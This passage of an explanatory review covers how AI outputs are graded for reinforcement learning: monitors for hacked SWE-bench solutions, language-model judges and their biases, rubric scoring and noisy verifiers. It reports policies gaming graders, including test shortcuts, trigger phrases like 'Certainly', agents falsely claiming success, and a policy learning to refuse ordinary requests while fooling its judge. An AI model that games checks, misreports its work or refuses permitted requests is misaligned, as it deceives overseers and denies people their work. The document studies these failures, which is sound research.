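| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked solutions, averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean solutions dropped sharply.

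The paper's introduction attributes these results to both the filter and the monitor, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor. A bigger problem is that the monitor used in training is also used to determine which solutions count as clean. A policy can avoid the monitor's penalty by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that the monitor misses, and both would look the same in the table. The reviewing agent makes missed shortcuts less likely, but a human check of a sample of the "clean" solutions would have been better evidence. The improvement in ability may also be smaller than 20 points, because the model without the monitor might have been able to solve some of the tasks without the shortcuts it took.

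### Software that tests can't cover

Tests are not enough to grade some other kinds of software. A web page, for example, can run without errors and still look terrible. The Qwen team therefore used a less certain grader, a language model that judged pages from their code and screenshots. The policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click through each page in a browser and gave the judge a record of what happened. Training against this judge produced better pages without the growth in length.

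The team also used engineers' replies to a coding assistant as feedback. A language model labelled each reply as approving, disapproving or neutral. It labelled 20.0% of the replies as disapproving and only 3.5% as approving, not counting messages that opened a task, since satisfied people usually move on to the next request. Training on these labels raised the score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations.

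For whole projects written from scratch, the team had an agent inspect the code and write its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired a bug before grading, which hid it. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which the agent picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer and stricter set lowered it to 59.6%. A model trained on data the agent selected scored 23.5 on a test of such projects, compared with 21.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size. Training on all the data, about twice as much, gave 24.8, so the filter mainly saved computation.

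## Can a language model grade work that has no answer key?

No program can check whether a condolence letter has the right tone, or whether medical advice covers everything the patient needs to know. Developers often have a language model judge such work instead. On records of agents doing computer tasks, the best judges agree with careful human reviewers about nine times out of ten. They do much worse on work that looks finished but isn't. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

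### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the work to grade, the criteria and instructions for the verdict. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the judge that it is an expert reviewer and show it two attempts at the same task. They ask it to analyse both, then rate the correctness of each from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct), with 10 as borderline.

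A judge can also grade one answer at a time, with a score or a pass or fail. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which comparing two answers often gave less noisy results that were closer to people's preferences. But a comparison produces a winner even if both answers are wrong, so it can't show whether the winner is good enough. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since 20 answers make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by comparing each answer with two others, then comparing all of them with a few early leaders. With three leaders, that takes 74 comparisons.

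Judges often write out their reasoning before the verdict, as generative verifiers do when they check maths solutions, but this doesn't always help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Having them reason first lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2%. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found that extra thinking added a few points for the weakest judges of computer tasks and almost nothing for the strongest.

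The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same work. When Sun and colleagues re-ran judges with some randomness in their output, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed. Averaging several grades reduces this random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate long answers.

### Order, length and familiar style

To test whether order affects a judge, researchers show it the same two answers twice and swap their positions. A judge that picks the first answer both times is responding to position. In Kohli's test on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the prompt warned against position bias and the order was random, but all nine judges still leaned towards the answer labelled A. A strict scoring method counts a verdict as right only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Random guessing then scores 25%, and always choosing A scores zero. Kwok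 and colleagues instead arrange their first round so that each answer appears once in each position.

To test whether a judge favors longer answers, researchers can pad an answer with repetition and see whether its grade rises. The Qwen team's web-page judge rewarded ever longer code.

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, because its own answers may be better. Suppose a judge picks its own answer over another model's in 60 of 100 pairs, while people pick that answer in 50. The 10-point difference is the sign of bias. In a related test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed only who appeared to have written it. Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply. Hiding who wrote the answer would remove that effect, but a judge might still favour writing that resembles its own.

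### Reading a finer score from the judge

Judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties. Kwok and colleagues found ties in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. To avoid these ties, they average all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. Suppose that for one attempt the judge gives 10% to a score of 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, and for another it gives 30%, 60% and 10%. Both attempts would get a whole-number score of 4, but their averages are 4.2 and 3.8.

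They also repeat the grading several times and split the task into several criteria. If $p_{c,k}(g)$ is the probability of score $g$ on criterion $c$ in repeat $k$, the average score for that criterion and repeat is

$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g} g \cdot p_{c,k}(g)$$

and the final score is the mean of $s_{c,k}$ over all the criteria and repeats.

For Terminal-Bench, the criteria were whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. The researchers measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one:

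| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 grading to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From any one criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains overlap, since no combination did better than 78.3%.

In one example, two attempts both made a database query faster, but only one compared the new query's results with the original's on the real database. In 100 gradings on a scale from 1 to 5, an ordinary judge scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and gave both the same score 88 times. The new method scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and lower 23 times. If a coin toss broke the ties, the ordinary judge would pick correctly about 56 times, so the new method is better for choosing an attempt. But the ordinary judge never scored the wrong attempt higher, and a developer could have treated its ties as a reason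 to check further.

Using this method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose from three attempts, each by a different model, and reached 78.2%, only slightly above the 76.8% that the best of those models scored alone. The gain over ordinary judging was much larger for pairs of robot videos, where the same model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.4%.

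### Judges that accept failed work

In all of these tests, a judge chooses between attempts. Someone who has given an agent a job also needs to know whether it succeeded, and Sun and colleagues tested how well 27 models could judge that. They collected 1,019 records of agents using websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people reviewed each record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the records. The models saw the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

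The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. The researchers also put together 284 harder cases, mostly ones on which the reviewers had disagreed. Its accuracy there was 69.7%, about the same as calling every record a failure, because 70% of them were. These results separate the two kinds of error:

| Judge | All records: successes accepted | All records: failures caught | Hard records: successes accepted | Hard records: failures caught |
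|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |

Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of an incomplete task. In many of the hard failures, the agent's last message claimed success, as in the flight-booking example.

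Judges seem to accept such claims because they rely more on the agent's text than on the screenshots. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw made little difference to accuracy. Relying on the text is sometimes reasonable, since it includes actions that the last five screenshots may not show. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points.

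Kwok and colleagues' method might not fix this, because repeated grading doesn't remove any consistent tendency a judge has to believe the agent. A separate criterion that asks for evidence of completion might help more. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it. Using only the best judges is expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to run on the full set, or roughly 10 cents a verdict, so a million verdicts for a training run would cost about $100,000.

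### Why nine judges are worth about two

Kohli tested majority voting with nine models from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the sentence task, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. If the judges had made independent mistakes, the vote should have been right about 94% of the time, given each judge's accuracy.

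A formula from survey statistics converts shared mistakes into a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

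Agreement among the judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, but if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A judge's answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the majority of 100 people. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But this can't explain the whole result, because the same judges were worth only 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the right answers are less open to dispute.

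Other panels have the same problem to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. This can mislead someone comparing two sets of answers. In the paper's repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a statistical test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

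Using judges from different companies somewhat reduces the correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller, and the two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

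A panel can still be useful. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single configuration. Kohli's best single judge beat the panel on three of four datasets, but identifying that judge required the right answers. When a developer doesn't have those answers, using a panel at least avoids the risk of choosing a bad judge.

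Sun and colleagues found that a vote among three top judges was about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge in their pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the records, but nobody knows in advance which judge to trust on which record.

### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. Suppose a man asks whether his mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a headache. The answer advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but doesn't explain why. An invented rubric might score it like this:

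| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains that the combination can cause bleeding | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Tells her to stop taking warfarin | −5 | Avoided | 5 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the score. The weights of the positive criteria an answer meets are added to the sizes of the weights for the errors it avoids, and the sum is divided by the total size of all the weights. This answer scores 12 / 15, or 0.8. An empty reply would score 0.33, because it also avoids telling her to stop taking warfarin.

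The score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. If the answer says only that the two drugs "don't mix well" and the judge counts this as an explanation of bleeding, the score rises from 0.8 to 1. A more careful judge could correct that mistake. But if the answer recommends twice the safe dose of paracetamol, the score remains 0.8 even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, because the rubric doesn't mention the dose.

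### What a stronger judge fixes

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of error by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubrics. The reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time, and the strong judge did so 92.1% of the time.

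Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. So the strong judge greatly reduced wrong verdicts but didn't eliminate them.

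The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items.

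The researchers looked for omissions in the rubrics by comparing the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge. The reference panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

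The same three models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so the difference must come largely from the rubric. No experts decided which answers were better, and the panel's models may all miss the same things. But a general bias towards long answers can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter originals.

The rubrics' contents suggest a cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something unwanted was absent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might add. The researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would solve the problem. Overall quality declined less with the strong judge than with the weak one, particularly in science, where the drop was 0.31 points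 instead of 1.65.

Better rubrics can help too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark when trained on rubrics written with the help of reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a fixed list of criteria with a critic trained to name the criterion that an answer is most likely to fail. An outside tool then checks the answer against that criterion. The method needs a reliable way to check, such as Wikipedia for the facts in a biography.

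### Judges trained for the job

Developers can also train a smaller model as a judge, which costs less than prompting a frontier model for every verdict. Singh and colleagues tested how well such judges evaluate answers from newer models. They trained three open models to pick the right one of two answers to competition maths problems, using labels from an answer key. Some answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others from newer or larger models that solved 42% to 50%.

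Judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. This is partly because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found. The training data also mattered, since training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges mostly still worked on the weaker models' answers, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on such answers.

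All the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. Part of their apparent skill may therefore come from having learned the answers to the training questions, so a developer should test a judge on new questions.

Sun and colleagues had more success with judges for computer tasks. They trained two open models on about 100,000 judgements from other models, keeping only records on which nearly all the strong judges agreed. This filter can't remove mistakes that the judges share, and the panel studies suggest that such mistakes are common. Even so, the larger model scored 62.7% on the hard records, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61.6%, though it still accepted about 40% of the failures among them. The researchers estimate that their models cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier judges. They also report that training made the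 models less likely to accept failures on benchmarks outside the training data.

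## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect grader?

Every grader described so far makes mistakes, but developers still train models against them. The damage depends less on how many mistakes a grader makes than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. But if the grader wrongly accepts some kind of answer that the policy can reliably produce, training can stall, or destroy the ability it was meant to improve, while the recorded score keeps rising. Remedies exist for particular kinds of mistake, but nobody has yet shown that one remedy handles all of them.

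### One wrong verdict among eight

GRPO, the training method behind R1, scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that question. This score is called the advantage. When a grader accepts two of eight answers, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73.

Now suppose those two answers are right, but the grader also accepts a wrong one. The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484, so the three accepted answers each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. Training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each right one, and reinforces each right answer a quarter less than before.

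The same mistake does more harm on a question that the policy can't solve yet. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader rejects them all, training changes nothing. If the grader accepts one by mistake, that answer gets +2.65, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat it.

When a grader accepts a wrong answer, the effect on the model depends on why the grader accepted it. If it was a fluke, the grader will probably reject a similar answer next time, and the updates will roughly cancel out. If the grader accepts every answer of that sort, each update makes the model more likely to produce another wrong answer that the grader accepts.

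### Random mistakes and the size of the signal

A grader's mistakes are random, in the sense used here, if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and not on its wording, its format or the question. For a grader like this, one number summarises how much the policy can learn:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.1, and the difference, 0.7, is $J$. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels what right and wrong answers earn in common, so the policy learns only from the difference. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

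Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's answers to a question are either good or bad, and the share $p$ of bad ones changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether bad answers become rarer or more common. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the answers are bad, so the policy learns slowly from questions that it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If it never produces a good answer, $p$ stays at 1 and no grader can help.

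In this model, random grading mistakes slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as $J$ is positive. A grader with a $J$ of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt, and the trained ones did as follows:

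| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of the change matches the prediction in every row. The claim about the end point is harder to judge because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind. The basic equation also omits the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. When Rad and colleagues add it, learning settles at a level that depends on $J$, so more training wouldn't close the gap.

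In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives seem to hurt training more than false negatives do. The division by the standard deviation may be the reason. In groups of eight answers where one in ten is right on average, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.76 under the strict grader, which never accepts a wrong answer, and by about 0.60 under the lenient one. If nine in ten answers are right, the two figures swap. The model in this experiment was mostly wrong, which favored the strict grader. I would expect training on easy questions to show a smaller difference or even the opposite one.

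### How much noise can training take?

In some cases, a model still learns a lot from an imperfect grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that right answers to those questions counted as wrong and wrong answers counted as right. That leaves a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. With half of the questions flipped, it didn't learn, as the theory predicts for a $J$ of 0.

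But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were flipped. $J$ was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. So tolerance for grading errors depends partly on the model, and $J$ doesn't measure that dependence.

It also matters whether the noise affects all the answers to a question or only single answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Without noise, the trained model averaged 0.890 on the validation problems. Flipping all the test results for up to 20% of the groups of answers to the same problem lowered the score by less than one point, and flipping them for 30% lowered it by about two. The validation set had only 90 problems, though, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of nearly three points.

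Flipping the results for 10% of individual answers gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.883 when 10% of whole groups were flipped and 0.884 without noise. This comparison rests on two runs, but the way advantages are calculated makes it plausible. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens to 10% of the groups, 90% of the updates push one way and 10% push the other, which leaves 80% of the signal. If all the answers to a question are wrong, flipping the whole group still gives them equal rewards, so their advantages stay at zero. Flipping just one of eight wrong answers gives that answer an advantage of +2.65, as in the earlier example.

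The training set-up also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The study used a fixed amount of training and a drift penalty but left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Mistakes that the policy can learn to cause

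Real graders rarely make mistakes at random. A checker that can't read a certain format rejects it every time. To see what such mistakes do, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used a task that a program can grade perfectly, adding and subtracting decimals (332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for example). They then planted one flaw at a time in the grader and trained two models against it. These are the shares of new problems that the finished models solved at the first attempt:

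| Flaw in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model started at 20.6%. Two separate training runs began from that point. The one with the correct grader raised it to 85.6%, and the one with the "python" flaw lowered it to 0.6%.

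The two keywords led to very different behaviour. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then did the sum more or less properly. With "python", it started writing pieces of code followed by an invented output, and so it stopped doing the arithmetic.

In the "Certainly" runs, learning stopped once nearly every answer contained the word, because a grader that accepts everything gives careless and careful answers the same reward. The "python" runs were worse because answers with that word were usually wrong, so each update also made the policy less likely to use approaches that worked.

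Egashira and colleagues put a number on this difference, which they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, take the set $S_t$ of answers that contain it, work out the advantage $A^*$ that a perfect grader would give each one, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that answers containing the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers calculated this for many three-word phrases in the untrained model's answers, then trained about 60 models, each against a grader that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

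| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases "Reason step by" and "Let me verify" were both associated with bad answers. "Reason step by" was common at the start of training, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was rarer, so correct answers replaced it before the grader's flaw could do much harm.

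A grader's error rate on a fixed test is a poor guide to what will happen in training. In one comparison, researchers started with a grader that wrongly accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. They then corrected the error in one direction, so that the grader still accepted answers that were slightly too high but not ones that were too low, or the reverse. The new grader made fewer mistakes but produced worse models, probably because it consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

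False negatives were much less dangerous than false positives. In one test, the grader rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model began answering in Chinese, and then learned to do the sums. The OLMo model kept answering in English but found a way to confuse the language detector. In both cases, the policy could still earn a reward by being right. But if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, whatever the policy does, the policy can't learn that subject from its rewards.

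These flaws were planted in an easy task. The same pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, but one small model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", and the flaw had no effect on it.

Real judges have comparable weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have found short, irrelevant pieces of text that make many language-model judges accept empty or wrong answers. Policies sometimes find such weaknesses on their own. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, five of ten training runs on maths problems with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers.

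Policies can't learn to exploit some of a grader's consistent mistakes, and these mistakes behave more like noise. When researchers trained models on answer keys containing the models' own typical errors, the loss in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. In another experiment, unit tests that accepted some faulty programs raised the training score but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

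### Overoptimisation

A reward model gives a score instead of a yes or no, so a policy can exploit it gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described how this typically happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). In experiments of this kind, a strong model stands in for human judgement. Researchers train a weaker grader on the strong model's preferences, train the policy against the weaker grader, and use the strong model to check the policy along the way. The policy's score from the weaker grader keeps rising, but its score from the strong model rises at first and then falls.

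An invented curve shows why this is awkward for developers. Let $d$ stand for how far training has moved the policy from where it began, and suppose the grader's score rises by one point per unit of $d$, while the true quality gained is

$$Q(d) = d\,(1 - 0.1\,d)$$

At first, quality and the score rise almost together. Quality peaks at $d = 5$, where the policy has gained 2.5 points and the score is 5. At $d = 10$, the gain is gone and the score is 10. The score doesn't show where quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure to know when to stop. A better grader would move the peak further out. With 0.05 in place of 0.1, quality would peak at $d = 10$ with a gain of 5 points.

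The early rise in quality isn't guaranteed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths against judges that saw each solution but had no answer key. Each judge's pass mark was set to accept 80% of right answers at the start. The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 33% of the test problems before training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, start → late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
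|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% |

At least for small models, this is the direct measurement of a verifier's errors during training that Gupta and Joshi found missing. Even the best judge here went from accepting about one in six wrong answers to accepting nearly half of them.

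The accepted answers were intelligible. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the solution correctly works out that three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran the same training with the answer key as the grader. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, which it hadn't done under any judge, so the judges seem to have held it back. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even with the key, so the judges explain its fall to 2% or 9% but not its failure to improve.

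### When the stronger judge is fooled as well

If a small judge is easy to exploit, a developer might try one that reasons before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in March in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, again using a strong model in place of people. The strong model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away. Others reasoned first, having learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. The researchers then trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the judges.

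Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up exploiting it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, this happened later and the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher before falling. But neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for drifting away from the original model prevented it.

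With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. On a chart, this looks like what a developer would want.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that led the judge to treat it as the correct response. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to prevent this, but gpt-oss-120b still accepted the refusals.

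The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The other two policies scored much lower there, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce this result.

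Ordinary tests of the judges would have given little warning of how policies would exploit them. On a scale of agreement with gpt-oss-120b where 100 is perfect, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 89.7 when given a rubric, and reasoning judges that had never seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85 to 86. Policies trained against these other judges still exploited them in the old way.

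The policies that fooled the strong model were those trained against judges that had copied its reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this to show that a judge needs access to that reasoning to be effective. It could also mean that the small judges had picked up the strong model's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that anything that fooled one would fool the other. I find the second reading at least as likely, given what the policy was writing. In either case, checking the policy against a stronger grader, the usual way of detecting overoptimisation, fails when the two graders share a weakness.

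### OpenAI's goblins

A flaw in the reward can affect a model's word choice without making its answers wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explained why the company's models had started using so many goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI traced most of the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That makes the word about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. When OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks, the reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, could also have caused some of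 the mentions.

This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing a model's answers as examples in later training, so that a habit encouraged by one reward can end up in the examples for everything else. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

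OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward, and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins.

OpenAI mentions a "reward signal" but doesn't say how it was built. It might have been a reward model, a judge with a rubric or something else, so we can't tell from this case which kind of grader is prone to this. The case does show that even a small bias can matter. Nobody would call one mention of a goblin in an answer a mistake, and a person checking the grader's verdicts one by one would probably have agreed with most of them.

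### Random rewards that seemed to work

When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. This was a surprise because, according to the theory above, a policy shouldn't learn anything from a grader that scores answers at random. Gupta and Joshi describe the dispute that followed.

Random rewards did little to improve Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. Even the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, so the random rewards weren't improving mathematical ability in general.

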